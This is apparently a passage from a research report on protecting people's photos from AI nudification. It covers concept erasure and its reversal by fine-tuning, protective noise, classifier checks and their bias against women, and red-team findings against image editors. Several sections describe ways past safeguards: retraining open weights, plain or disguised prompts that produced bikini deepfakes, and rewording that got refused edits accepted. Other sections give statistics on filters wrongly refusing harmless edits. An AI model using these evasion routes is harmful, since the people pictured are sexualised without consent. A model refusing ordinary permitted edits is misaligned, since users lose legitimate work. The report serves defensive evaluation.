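People often fine-tune a model for innocent reasons, such as teaching it what their dog looks like. Li and colleagues tested whether such fine-tuning interferes with concept erasure. They used seven methods to erase nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.5, then fine-tuned each of the seven resulting models on four photos of a dog.

One method, Co-Erasing, at first failed on only 2 per cent of ordinary test prompts, but after the dog photos it failed on 30 per cent. On prompts that software had optimised to defeat the erasure, failures rose from 12 to 77 per cent. The detector may have counted some bare feet as failures, but the same detector was used before and after the dog photos, so the rise is real.

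Li and colleagues propose a remedy called SHACE, which works on attention heads, the components that control how parts of the picture and the prompt influence one another. Some heads barely change during later fine-tuning. SHACE leaves the 30 most stable heads alone and applies the erasure to the rest. After fine-tuning on the dog photos, its failure rate rose only from 2 to 6 per cent on ordinary prompts, and from 14 to 26 per cent on optimised ones.

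The explanation is less certain than the result. In a parallel test that erased guns, failures rose from zero to 34 per cent when no heads were spared. Sparing the 30 most stable heads limited failures to 6 per cent, but sparing 30 random heads limited them to 4 per cent. Choosing the stable heads helped only against optimised prompts, where failures after fine-tuning were 16 per cent instead of 42 per cent.

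None of this stops someone who deliberately retrains the model on sexual pictures. Li and colleagues concede that erasure methods, including theirs, offer no general guarantee against that, and *TEA* (2026), which describes another recent method, puts such retraining outside its scope. Kamachee and colleagues cite one method that resisted up to 2,500 steps of training on sexual content. That would slow an attacker who has the model's weights, but they could continue training beyond that point.

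### Why open weights are different

When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can check each result, repair a weakness or withdraw the model. It can't do any of this to copies people have downloaded, and those people can switch off any filter that came with the model. Black Forest Labs now advises against using FLUX.1 Kontext for new projects and offers FLUX 3 Image Klein as its newest open-weight image model, but copies of Kontext remain on other people's computers. Kontext's licence requires operators to filter or review the pictures it makes. The company said it might contact known operators at random to check that they were doing so, which leaves out any operators it doesn't know about.

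Changes to the weights are the only safeguard that stays with an open-weight model after it is downloaded, so they matter most for these models, even though people who have the weights can also undo them. Creţu and colleagues conclude that filtering images of children out of the training data gives open-weight models no protection, because fine-tuning can restore even a concept that the filter removed perfectly. Kamachee and colleagues think that obstacles still reduce harm, and they reject the argument that safeguards on new models are pointless once unsafe models are in circulation.

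These positions are partly compatible. Creţu and colleagues measured what a determined person can do, while most people who want a fake nude probably won't retrain a model. But they don't have to, because one skilled person can retrain a model and share it. When Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of them and uploaded them to Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models, where some stayed up for nearly five months. Safeguards in a model's weights will help much more if hosting sites also remove retrained copies quickly.

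It would help to know how much retraining each model can withstand. Kamachee and colleagues looked at the developers of ten popular open-weight video generators and found none that reported testing this. Black Forest Labs expects its safeguards to make retraining harder but said that its FLUX.2 evaluation could not measure this effect directly. Even a model that withstood retraining would protect the person in a photo only from edits made with that model, since anyone who wants to make a fake nude of them can use another.

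### Adding noise to the photograph

Protective perturbation puts the defence in the photo. Before posting a picture $x$, its owner adds a pattern of noise $\delta$ that is too faint to notice but upsets the model that later tries to edit it. Software looks for the pattern that does the most damage:

$$\max_{\delta}\; D\big(\text{edit}(x+\delta)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \eta$$

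Here $D$ measures how badly the edit goes wrong and $\eta$ is the largest change allowed to any pixel value. The approach is appealing because the person in the photo doesn't have to rely on a developer's goodwill, but it doesn't protect pictures that are already online or that friends post without the noise.

Four tools show the main ways to protect a photo from editing by adding noise to it. PhotoGuard disturbs the compressed version of the photo that the model works from. DiffusionGuard attacks the model's first noise-removal step, and AdvPaint attacks its attention. DiffVax trains a separate network to produce the protective noise in one pass, which avoids a slow search for each photo.

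### BODYBENCH

According to *BODYBENCH* (Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues, 2026), nobody had tested these tools against nudification until November 2026. Earlier tests typically kept the person and changed the background, for example to a gaming convention, whereas nudification keeps the face and background and changes the body.

Qiwei and colleagues used an image model to generate 648 fictional adults, because undressing photos of real people would have caused the harm they were studying. They made three pictures for each combination of two genders, 27 nationalities and four settings, with everyone wearing a long-sleeved shirt and jeans. Each picture had 11 masks marking regions to edit, giving 7,128 pairs of picture and mask. The masks covered the body, the face, the surroundings, combinations of these, a box around the whole person, and the body with a wider margin. After applying each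 defence, they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5's inpainting model to undress the person.

Their main measure, sexualisation $S$, runs from 0 to 2. A picture gets one point if NudeNet detects an exposed part, plus the share of the body that is bare skin. The DefenseScore is $1 - S/2$, so 1 is a perfect defence. It is an average over pictures, and a score of 0.95 doesn't mean 95 per cent of attacks failed. The table gives scores for the versions of each tool that assume an attack on the body.

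| Defence | Attack on exactly the expected region | Slightly larger region | Largest region tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| DiffusionGuard | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| AdvPaint | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.28 |
| DiffVax | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.10 |

The unprotected pictures scored 0.49 in the first column because the inpainting model often failed even without protective noise. On this measure, pictures protected with PhotoGuard and DiffusionGuard did worse than unprotected ones. DiffVax did better but left obvious noise. Only AdvPaint worked well, and only when the defender had guessed the attacker's region exactly, which nobody posting a photo can do. When the attack also covered the surroundings, AdvPaint's score dropped to 0.39, compared with 0.19 for unprotected pictures.

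Qiwei and colleagues say that such mismatches make every method collapse, which is a little too strong for AdvPaint. It still scored 0.74 for the slightly larger region, against 0.15 for unprotected pictures in the same column, which are the fair comparison. But the person in the photo is protected only if every attempt fails.

The benchmark also measured whether the results looked natural and whether the face still matched. On the expected region, AdvPaint lowered the naturalness score from 21.9 to 19.3, while the other tools hardly changed it. PhotoGuard, DiffusionGuard and AdvPaint cut the face-match score from 0.60 to about 0.1. Qiwei and colleagues give little credit for this when the body is still nude, because the attacker already has the face in the original photo.

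Earlier studies had judged these tools largely by how much the noise changed the edited picture, pixel by pixel. Two common measures of this kind barely correlated with the DefenseScore (−0.16 and −0.18). The noise can change many pixels by blurring the background and still leave the nude body intact, so good results on those measures are almost no evidence that a tool protects against nudification.

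The tools may protect photos less well than the table suggests. Qiwei and colleagues tested only one old inpainting model, the one all four tools were built for, and they expect the noise to work less well on others. They did not try removing the noise before editing, which earlier research had found can greatly weaken such defences. The noise also sometimes hid bare skin from the detector, which would make the tools look more effective than they were. Nor did they test instruction-based editors, which need no mask. Treatment with one of these tools is not a good reason for someone to post a photo they would otherwise keep private.

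## Checking the request, the uploaded photo and the result

A company that runs an image editor on its own servers can supplement the model's training by checking the written request, the uploaded photo, the two together, and the finished picture before the user receives it. Each check uses different information. The request "put her in a summer dress" doesn't show that the girl in the photo is 14, for example, and the company can't tell from a finished picture of a woman in a bikini that she was wearing a coat in the original.

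### The written request

OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0 describes text classifiers, programs that sort requests into allowed and violating ones before the image model receives them. These classifiers work against users who say plainly what they want. They can't catch harm that depends on the photo, since "take off the jacket" is harmless if a jumper shows at the collar and less harmless if no other clothing is visible. They also wouldn't have helped the reporter whose shirt Google's editing tool removed, because he hadn't asked for that.

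Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, measured how heavily editing services depend on the text of a request. They paired each of 660 pictures, half of them safe and half unsafe, with the same nine requests. The pictures came from 11 risk categories, such as hate, violence and sexual content. Three requests were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness, three asked the editor to blur or tone down sensitive content, and three were harmful. Because every picture got the same requests, any difference in how the services responded to safe and unsafe pictures had to come from the pictures.

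Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87.1 per cent of the harmful requests, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini refused 81.6 per cent. When the wording was harmful, the share of requests allowed differed between safe and unsafe pictures by only 0.4 percentage points for Gemini and 0.2 for the OpenAI model. When a neutral request came with an unsafe picture, Gemini refused only 24.2 per cent of the time and the OpenAI model 22.4 per cent. A hosted version of Alibaba's Qwen editor blocked 7.2 per cent of the harmful requests, and the same model running on the researchers' own computers blocked none.

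The OpenAI model also refused one of the harmful requests every time and allowed another a third of the time, although OpenAI's moderation tool gave the two texts identical scores. Yang and colleagues suspect that individual words trigger the refusals. If so, the filter could block a shop whose product description happens to contain one of those words, yet allow a malicious request that avoids them.

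Both models are older, and the researchers recorded only whether each service returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful. They also admit that whether a service should refuse to brighten an unsafe picture is debatable.

### The uploaded photo

Checks on the photo can establish whether it is itself illegal and roughly how old the person looks. OpenAI used a tool from the child-protection organisation Thorn to check every upload to the image generator it launched in March 2025 against known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The company rejected confirmed matches, banned the accounts and reported them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such reports. A classifier also looked for CSAM that nobody had catalogued yet.

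A further classifier sorted uploads into those with a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it recognised 97 per cent of the realistic children but only 78 per cent of the realistic adults. One in five of the pictures it labelled as showing a child, about 270 in all, did not show one. Erring towards the child label seems right for this check, because a false alarm usually only stops an adult from editing their own photo.

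The photo check does much less against nudification, because the upload, such as a staff portrait, shows somebody fully dressed and contains nothing for the filter to detect. Services are good at noticing nudity when an upload contains it. In tests by Yang and colleagues, the picture made more difference for sexual content than for any other category. With safe pictures from that category, Gemini allowed 65 per cent of all requests and the OpenAI model 60 per cent, close to the two-thirds that a service refusing only the harmful requests would allow. With unsafe pictures, they allowed 24 and 15 per cent.

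### The request and the photo together

Checking the request and the photo together can settle some of the ambiguous cases. The photo can show whether a hem is visible under the coat, whether "make it shorter" refers to a beard or a skirt, and whether the person to be put in a swimsuit looks like a teenager.

OpenAI added a combined analysis of this kind in September 2026, with ChatGPT Images 2.5. OpenAI says the new version also uses large language models instead of special-purpose text classifiers to check requests against its policies, and that its monitor for pictures is now trained to reason about what the user intends. In the company's own tests, slightly fewer unsafe pictures reached users than with Images 2.0, though the difference could be due to chance.

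The result depends on the starting noise as well as the request and the photo, so even a perfect reading of both can't predict exactly what body the model will make up. Examining that body requires checking the finished picture.

### Body parts, nudity scores and written policies

A service can check the finished picture with a body-part detector, a nudity score for the whole image, or a multimodal model, which takes both pictures and text as input. It can check uploaded photos with the same kinds of software.

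A body-part detector such as NudeNet labels each part it finds, and the company decides which labels count. *VisualErase* counts only recognisable female breasts or nipples, genitals, anuses and bare buttocks, which is almost the same as the EU's list. It does not count swimwear, underwear, men's chests or bare skin in general.

The company also chooses how confident the detector must be before a detection counts. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) sets this threshold at 0.8, above the default, because NudeNet raises too many false alarms at lower settings. A higher threshold also lets more real nudity through. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested a detector of this kind on pictures with obvious nudity and found that it missed 21 per cent of the nudity in one set of real photographs and 12 per cent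 in generated images. False alarms stayed below 1 per cent, but pictures chosen for obvious nudity offer few opportunities for them.

A whole-image score reduces the picture to one number. Early versions divided the number of skin-coloured pixels by the total. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (2024) criticises this method because it is sensitive to lighting and skin colour and relies on fixed ratios. Later versions use neural networks. *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering* (Leu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) examined three of these "not safe for work" (NSFW) classifiers. One sorts pictures into five categories, including "porn" and "sexy", and flags those that score above 0.7 for porn. Another learned from about 242,000 labelled examples. The third, the safety checker in Stable Diffusion 1.5, measures how close a picture is to 17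 concepts that its makers have not disclosed and returns a black square if it is too close, but it also flagged pictures of sausages and doughnuts.

The way a developer calculates the score can determine whether a filter blocks ordinary swimwear photos. *Large image datasets* (2020) used a classifier with the same five categories but added up the scores for "porn", "sexy" and "hentai" (pornographic cartoons). In ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photos, pictures in the class "bikini, two-piece" had an average combined score of 0.859 out of 1. A threshold of 0.7 would therefore block much of an ordinary swimwear catalogue. The same class contained 24 confirmed voyeuristic beach pictures, which a nudity score can't distinguish from photos of people who posed willingly.

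Multimodal models can take more of the context into account because they judge a picture against a written policy. OpenAI uses one, which it calls a safety reasoning model, to check both inputs and results. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) trains such a model first to describe an unsafe picture in detail and then to turn the description into a refusal. This is meant to let a company change its rule by rewriting the policy, and the paper tests it with edited pictures under different policies. The researchers had planned to turn safe pictures into harmful ones as well as the reverse, but the editor, Google's Nano Banana, would not produce explicitly harmful content. The test therefore leaves out edits from safe to harmful, which matter most in nudification.

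A better model doesn't help if the policy mentions only the finished picture.

### Comparing the result with the upload

Suppose one user uploads a beach photo of a woman in a bikini and asks for a bluer sky, while another uploads a photo of a colleague in a winter coat and asks for a bikini. A nudity score computed only from the edited images could be the same for both, and then any threshold would block both or allow both.

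Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used a measure that could separate them. They were studying reward models, programs trained to predict which pictures people will like, rather than photo editing. They generated a picture $x_0$, adjusted its starting noise until a reward model gave it a better score, and compared the final picture $x^*$ with the first:

$$\Delta_{\text{nsfw}} = \text{nsfw}(x^*) - \text{nsfw}(x_0), \qquad \Delta_{\text{skin}} = \text{skin}(x^*) - \text{skin}(x_0)$$

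Here $\text{nsfw}$ is 1 if a classifier flags the picture and 0 if it doesn't, and $\text{skin}$ is the bare skin of the body as a share of the whole visible person, including face, hair and clothes. If an edit removes a jacket, the change in $\text{skin}$ can show it even when the classifier's answer stays the same.

The rate of flagged pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men when a reward model called PickScore was used. A service that generates several versions of an edit and shows the one with the best quality score may likewise be choosing the one with the least clothing.

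In an editor, $x_0$ would be the upload and $x^*$ the result. If bare skin makes up 60 per cent of the visible person in the beach photo both before and after the edit, the change is zero. If it rises from 5 per cent in the coat photo to 60 per cent in the bikini picture, the change is 0.55. With a single threshold on this change, the service can allow the first edit and block the second.

A skin ratio alone would still mislead when the frame changes. If the model extends a headshot into a full-length figure in a T-shirt and shorts, the bare arms and legs raise the ratio although no clothing was removed. A better check would record each body part as bare, covered or outside the frame. If a part goes from covered to bare, the model has undressed it. If it goes from outside the frame to bare, the question is whether ordinary clothing would leave it bare, so bare knees would pass.

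For a face swap, the editor also needs to identify which upload the face came from. It could use face-matching software, as Qiwei and colleagues did when they tested whether people were still recognisable.

Detector errors can also distort the comparison. If the detector misses an exposed body part in the upload but finds it in the result, an unchanged picture looks like an undressing. The detector will probably make the same errors on nearly identical pictures, so this should happen less often than its miss rates suggest. However, Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test their measure as a filter on live edits. OpenAI's descriptions of Images 2.0 and 2.5 include a check of the final picture but don't mention comparing it with the upload.

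### How many violations the layers caught

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with prompts written to produce pictures that violate its policies, not only those on sexual content. An AI grader judged each picture ten times, and OpenAI combined the judgements into a consensus. It then counted how many of the violating pictures its checks on prompts and images would have stopped.

In instant mode, the model draws what the user requests. In thinking mode, it reasons first, and OpenAI has trained it to answer harmful requests with safe completions. Violations were so rare in thinking mode that OpenAI reran the prompts to collect enough of them.

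| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Violating pictures | 685 (22.0% of all) | 464 (6.7% of all) |
| Caught by the image check | 598 | 357 |
| Caught only by the prompt check | 60 | 49 |
| Missed by both | 27 | 58 |
| Recall of the two checks combined | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Missed pictures as a share of all | 0.87% | 0.84% |

The last row is the share of pictures that violate the policy multiplied by the share of those that the checks miss:

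$$0.220 \times 0.0394 \approx 0.0087 \qquad\qquad 0.0668 \times 0.125 \approx 0.0084$$

The final rates are therefore almost the same in the two modes. In instant mode the model draws many bad pictures and the checks catch nearly all of them. In thinking mode it draws less than a third as many, but the checks miss a larger share. Instant mode had only 27 failures, so the small difference between the final rates isn't meaningful.

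Thinking mode drew violations a third as often as instant mode, but the checks had lower recall in thinking mode, so a buyer who compared only one of these measures could reach the opposite conclusion from a buyer who compared only the other. Recall probably fell because safe completion had already dealt with the obvious requests, leaving the checks with harder ones. The prompt check alone caught 77 per cent of the violations in instant mode and 48 per cent in thinking mode, which fits that explanation.

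Having two checks is also worthwhile because each evidently catches much of what the other misses. In instant mode, the image check missed 12.7 per cent of violating pictures and the prompt check missed 22.8 per cent. If their errors were unrelated, about 2.9 per cent of violating pictures, or 20, would get past both checks, and the actual number was 27. In thinking mode, the same calculation gives 56, and the actual number was 58.

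Safe completion can work even when no check detects the danger, because the resulting picture contains nothing harmful. The service should say what it changed, for the sake of honest customers.

OpenAI's card gives no false-refusal rate for Images 2.0. This is a serious gap, because a system that blocked every request would score 100 per cent on these measures.

### When violations are rare

Nearly all the prompts in that test were attempts to cause trouble. Such attempts are less common in ordinary traffic, so even a check with low error rates can be wrong most of the time when it blocks something.

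Take a million edits, of which 1,000 violate the rule. Suppose the checks have a recall of 96 per cent and a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, meaning that they block one in a hundred of the harmless edits. They catch 960 violations and miss 40. They also block 1 per cent of the other 999,000 edits, which is 9,990. The precision, or the share of blocked edits that deserved it, is

$$\frac{960}{960 + 9{,}990} \approx 9\%$$

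About ten in eleven blocked users did nothing wrong. To lower that to one in two, the company would have to cut the false-positive rate to about 0.1 per cent.

These rates are illustrative. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), published on 4 November, reports that people make 4 billion images a week with the company's tools. At these rates, that would mean 160,000 missed violations and 40 million wrongful refusals a week. The true figures could be far lower or higher, since OpenAI hasn't published the share of requests that violate its rules or its current false-positive rate.

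With a precision of 9 per cent, a single flag is poor grounds for banning an account but a reasonable trigger for a slower second check. Suppose the second check confirms 95 per cent of the real violations and clears 90 per cent of the false alarms. The service then stops 912 violations and wrongly blocks 999 edits, which raises precision to about 48 per cent, but it lets another 48 violations through. A company can also respond to uncertain flags with a safe completion, so that a user flagged by mistake gets a picture with a different neckline rather than no picture.

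### Harmless edits that checks refuse

OpenAI published rates of missed violations and wrongful refusals for its March 2025 image generator. In conversations that outside testers wrote to probe the system, the checks on prompts and results let through violations in 4.5 per cent of cases and wrongly refused 5.9 per cent. When OpenAI also let the chat model refuse requests before they reached the image generator, violations fell to 2.9 per cent and wrongful refusals rose to 14.4 per cent.

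For erotic content, in a smaller set of 364 examples, the extra layer cut violations from 2.9 to 2.1 per cent and raised wrongful refusals from 8.8 to 11.6 per cent. The extra refusals are easier to justify if the violations are fake nudes of real people than if they are racy drawings of imaginary people, but the published scores don't separate the two.

Refusals were much rarer for prompts that resembled everyday use, at 0.7 per cent with every layer switched on. Those prompts contained only text, and refusals seem to be more common with uploaded photos. Yang and colleagues report that Gemini blocked 14.0 per cent of benign edits and the OpenAI model 11.5 per cent. Those averages include requests to blur or tone down an unsafe picture. Both services refused about a fifth of these, so someone trying to cover up a revealing photo could be turned away. For safe pictures alone, the results work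 out at about 11 per cent for Gemini and 7 per cent for the OpenAI model.

Those harmless pictures still came from risky themes, such as violence. On 200 everyday photos from another collection, the false-alarm rates fell to 3.6 and 0.7 per cent. Most false alarms therefore affect harmless edits of photos that resemble forbidden ones. In the sexual category, these are presumably photos taken on beaches, in gyms and in bedrooms.

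*OVERT* (2025) is a larger test of excessive caution, with 4,600 harmless prompts that sound risky and 1,785 unsafe ones. The unsafe prompts keep a model from scoring well by agreeing to everything. But the test covers only images generated from text, so it doesn't measure how a service handles a real person's holiday photo.

Users' complaints give a better idea of these errors. In *Image Generation*, a user who wanted a stranger removed from a holiday photo blamed the refusal on a girlfriend's bare shins. When a costume edit was refused, asking for "modesty tights" often got it accepted. The user also objected to paying for pictures that the service generated and then withheld.

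In a thread titled *Nano Banana Pro* on Google's forum, a swimwear designer wrote that the filter had blocked an image of a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle. Another user couldn't make a video of a fictional woman taking a selfie in a dress. People whose edits succeed have little reason to post, so we can't tell from such threads how common the errors are. Google may also have intended to refuse some of the swimwear images, and those refusals would reflect its policy rather than a filter error.

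### Women, skin tone and body size

Wrongful refusals can affect women more than men. Leu and colleagues ran their three whole-image classifiers on 22,734 photos of people from two collections, treating all the photos as harmless. In the worst case, a classifier flagged 18.5 per cent of the photos of women and 0.66 per cent of those of men. The same classifier flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people. Stable Diffusion's safety checker had a much smaller gap, 5.5 against 4.1 per cent on one collection and almost none on the other, so a large bias against women is not inevitable.

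To find out why, the researchers mapped which pixels contributed most to the wrong decisions. Women's faces were a stronger signal than men's bare torsos. In one picture, the classifier's decision depended on a woman's face, although the man beside her was wearing much less. Pictures of people eating also set off false alarms. The audit didn't match the men and women for clothing, so some of the gap may exist because the pictures of women were more revealing, but that can't explain why the faces mattered.

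Commercial tools have shown a similar pattern. An investigation carried by the Pulitzer Center, an American journalism organisation, found that AI tools rated women as more "racy" than men in comparable pictures. The reporters also tested a medical photo of a breast examination. Microsoft's software gave it a confidence score of 82 per cent for being "explicitly sexual in nature", while Amazon's classified it as explicit nudity. Amazon's label is arguably correct about the anatomy, but the photo doesn't support Microsoft's judgement that its purpose was sexual.

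All three classifiers in the audit wrongly flagged lighter-skinned people more often than darker-skinned people, in the worst case at 8.4 per cent against 1.9 per cent. Leu and colleagues advise caution because their data had about eight times as many pictures of lighter-skinned people. The lower rate isn't necessarily good news for people with darker skin, because a classifier that is worse at recognising dark skin would raise fewer false alarms about them but also miss more fake nudes of them. The audit measured only false alarms, partly because collecting sexual images to measure misses raises ethical problems.

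The audit didn't record body size, so it can't show whether larger people face more refusals. They plausibly might, because the same swimsuit design can leave more bare skin in the picture on a larger body, which would raise any score based on the proportion of skin-coloured pixels. Dividing the skin area by the area of the person instead of the whole picture would remove part of that effect, but not the part that comes from the garment covering a smaller share of the body.

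## What adversarial tests have found

When OpenAI ran adversarial tests on its own image system in September 2026, about 1 per cent of the hostile prompts resulted in an unsafe picture reaching the user. Other testers have reported success rates of 86 and 100 per cent for attacks on image editors. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the testers tried and what they counted as a failure, though the systems also differ.

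### ChatGPT Images 2.5

In the system card for ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI published results from prompts it wrote to produce pictures that break its policies on sexual content, violence, hate and other subjects. It ran the same prompts through the two new models, Sunburst and Flare, and the older Images 2.0, with the safety checks on. An automated evaluation sorted the results into three groups: the user would have received a safe picture, the checks would have blocked the request, or the user would have received an unsafe picture.

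| | Sexual content: safe picture | Sexual content: blocked | Sexual content: unsafe picture shown | "Other" category: unsafe picture shown | All categories: unsafe picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images 2.5 Sunburst | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.64% | 1.09% |
| Images 2.5 Flare | 14.5% | 84.5% | 1.04% | 1.53% | 1.41% |
| Images 2.0 | 10.4% | 87.6% | 2.07% | 2.08% | 1.64% |

For sexual content, the failure rate seems to have fallen by three quarters, from 2.07 per cent with Images 2.0 to 0.52 per cent with Sunburst. OpenAI doesn't give the number of prompts, but all nine percentages for sexual content fit a set of 193, with one failure for Sunburst, two for Flare and four for Images 2.0. A set twice as large with twice as many failures would fit too. If there were 193 prompts, Sunburst had only three fewer failures than Images 2.0.

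OpenAI reports that none of the differences in unsafe pictures shown was statistically significant, for sexual content or anything else. It used McNemar's test, which considers only the prompts on which two models had different outcomes. With so few failures, the test could hardly have found a difference in this category. Suppose Sunburst had not failed at all. Four prompts would then have separated it from Images 2.0, all in its favour, and the probability of so lopsided a split by luck is

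$$2 \times \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^4 = 0.125$$

The usual threshold for statistical significance is 0.05, and even a model with no failures would not have met it. The sexual-content results are therefore very weak evidence on whether Images 2.5 is safer than its predecessor. They do put a rough upper limit on the failure rate, since one failure in 193 is compatible with a true rate between almost zero and nearly 3 per cent on prompts of this kind.

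The other two outcomes show that OpenAI handles sexual prompts differently from the rest. Across all categories, 77 per cent of the prompts given to Sunburst ended in a safe picture, compared with nearly 88 per cent for hate and 10 per cent for sexual content. The system blocked almost all the other sexual prompts. It blocked some of these before the model had drawn anything, so the card doesn't show how many of the blocked prompts would have led to a harmful picture. Like the card for Images 2.0, this one gives no rate of false refusals.

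Fake nudes of real people may be counted outside the sexual-content category. OpenAI puts "fabricated or compromising depictions of real people" in a category called "Other", together with religious figures, religious satire, attempts to persuade the system to break its rules, and "image-based requests", and gives one rate for the whole category. If "image-based requests" means requests with an uploaded picture, the sexual-content prompts may have been mostly text, though OpenAI doesn't say so. Either way, the card has no separate figure for how often Images 2.5 undresses a person in a photo.

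The Images 2.0 row is also not comparable with the results that OpenAI published for the same product in April, because they come from different evaluations. In April, just under 0.9 per cent of the pictures generated were violations that got past the checks. The figure is now 1.64 per cent of prompts, but that doesn't mean the product got worse. OpenAI says that it has moved from matching pictures against a list of harms towards judging the real risk of the result.

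### FLUX.2 and its competitors

OpenAI tested a hosted service with every check in place. The most relevant comparison for open-weight models is one Black Forest Labs published in February 2026. The company had an outside firm, Cinder, attack its five open-weight FLUX.2 models before release. It also had Cinder run the same evaluation on popular open-weight models from other developers, including some built or funded by Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

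Cinder used about 3,800 prompts. Some were text alone, while others included one or more pictures with instructions to undress a clothed person, make someone look younger or merge several people into one scene. The request for a forbidden picture was open in some prompts and disguised in others. Human reviewers then judged whether each result was potential NCII or CSAM.

The FLUX.2 models had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as the other models. The small "klein" versions, which people are most likely to run on their own computers, had the fewest. Follow-up tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary filters would remove nearly all the remaining failures, as long as whoever runs the model keeps the filters on.

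The tenfold difference is large, and the use of human judges strengthens the design, but Black Forest Labs reported results only relative to the worst model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, and gave no absolute failure rates. A competitor could fail on 80 per cent of the prompts and the better model on 8 per cent, or the rates could be 10 per cent and 1 per cent. The risk of releasing the better model to the public would be very different in each case.

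The result also combines NCII with CSAM, and text prompts with edited photos. Models that could only generate from text faced only the text attacks, so the tests differed between models. The result doesn't show how often FLUX.2 undresses someone in an uploaded photo, either.

FLUX.2 had another advantage, because Cinder had tested early and intermediate versions of it and Black Forest Labs had used the findings to refine its safety training. As far as is known, the competitors had no such preparation. Some of FLUX.2's lead may therefore reflect practice for this particular test, though that seems unlikely to explain all of it. Black Forest Labs commissioned the evaluation and published the results itself. It doesn't say whether it paid Cinder, but companies normally pay for evaluations they commission.

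Black Forest Labs has since released a new generation of models. In October, *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) introduced an open-weight editor that accepts up to ten reference pictures and runs on gaming graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory. Fine-tuning tools were available from the first day. On 3 December, *Introducing FLUX 3.1 Image* (2026) announced a feature that lets users paint over an outfit and swap it for another.

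Both announcements promote speed and picture quality. Nobody seems to have published a comparison like Cinder's for either model, and the February figures can't replace one because the new models have different weights and features.

A second outside firm, Alice, has tested FLUX. *Scaling Safety for Text-to-Image and Image-to-Image Generation Through Red Teaming* (2026) describes how Alice's specialists wrote hundreds of adversarial prompts ahead of major releases. Before safety training, early versions could produce NCII and other sexually explicit pictures, and Black Forest Labs used the findings for retraining. Alice sells this kind of testing and published the account as a customer success story. The account gives no failure rates, so readers can't tell how many problems remained.

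### Failing every time

*When the Editing Intent Is Split* (2026) tests seven image editors on 766 harmful requests from ten risk categories, with AI models as judges. FLUX.2 klein 9B, one of the FLUX.2 models that did well with Cinder, had a failure rate of 100 per cent in October, as did open-weight editors from Alibaba and JD.com. The paper attributes this to the absence of a safeguard model, a separate program that checks requests and can refuse them.

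Both results can be right. Cinder's judges looked at whether the finished picture showed an identifiable person undressed, and FLUX.2 sometimes avoided that by ignoring the request or cropping the picture. The October paper's explanation for the 100 per cent suggests that attacks were counted as successful whenever nothing rejected the request. A bare model cannot reject requests, so it would fail every time on that measure, even if the picture it drew was harmless. The October test also covers a wider range of harms than NCII and CSAM, which Black Forest Labs had specifically trained FLUX.2 against.

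In February, *When the Prompt Becomes Visual* (2026) reported that a new kind of attack succeeded 85.7 per cent of the time, on average, against four commercial editors. The benchmark includes tasks such as tampering with copyright, where the attack succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time against OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and 41.3 per cent against Google's Nano Banana Pro, so the average isn't a nudification rate. High rates are also to be expected in a paper that introduces an attack, since its purpose is to show that the attack works. The results show that someone who has studied the safeguards can beat them, but not how well the safeguards hold up against a teenager with a classmate's photo.

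In the same paper, adding a short safety instruction made a poorly protected version of Alibaba's Qwen editor about as safe as the leading commercial systems. An operator can add such an instruction without retraining the model, but someone who runs the model at home can leave it out.

### Clothed women in bikinis

The best-known outside test required much less expertise. In December 2025, WIRED's *Google’s and OpenAI’s Chatbots Can Strip Women in Photos Down to Bikinis* described a Reddit thread in which someone asked for a photo of a woman in a sari to be edited to show her in a bikini. After WIRED contacted Reddit, the company removed the request and the resulting picture and banned the forum, which had more than 200,000 followers.

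Mwende (2025), in *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes*, reports that WIRED then ran its own "limited tests", in which basic prompts in plain English got both Gemini and ChatGPT to turn photos of fully clothed women into bikini deepfakes. Limited tests can't give a failure rate, but like Jess Weatherbed's test of Grok Imagine, they establish that an ordinary user could get such a picture without technical skill.

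Google replied that it has clear policies against using its tools to generate "sexually explicit content" and keeps updating the tools to reflect them. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had loosened some guardrails earlier that year for adult bodies in non-sexual situations. The spokesperson added that OpenAI prohibits altering another person's likeness without consent and acts against users who make explicit deepfakes, including by banning accounts.

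The replies describe two different rules. Editing a stranger's photo to put her in a bikini breaks OpenAI's rule, because she never agreed to the change. It breaks Google's only if a bikini is sexually explicit, and most people would say it usually isn't. A tester who held each company to its own stated rule could therefore record a failure for ChatGPT and none for Gemini on two nearly identical pictures.

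If OpenAI deliberately relaxed its limits on adult bodies, as its admission suggests, then in some of the cases WIRED found, the product may have been working as designed on a request nobody had planned for. An extra nudity filter would not fix that, but comparing the edited image with the uploaded photo might.

Google and OpenAI have both replaced the models they offered in December 2025, so WIRED's result applies to products that are at least a generation old. According to gen-ai.news' *OpenAI, Google pushing new AI models easily tricked into making nudes* (2026), security researchers reported in October that they could still get newer models from both companies to produce nudes with "relative consistency", a phrase too vague to compare with a percentage.

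### Comparing the rates

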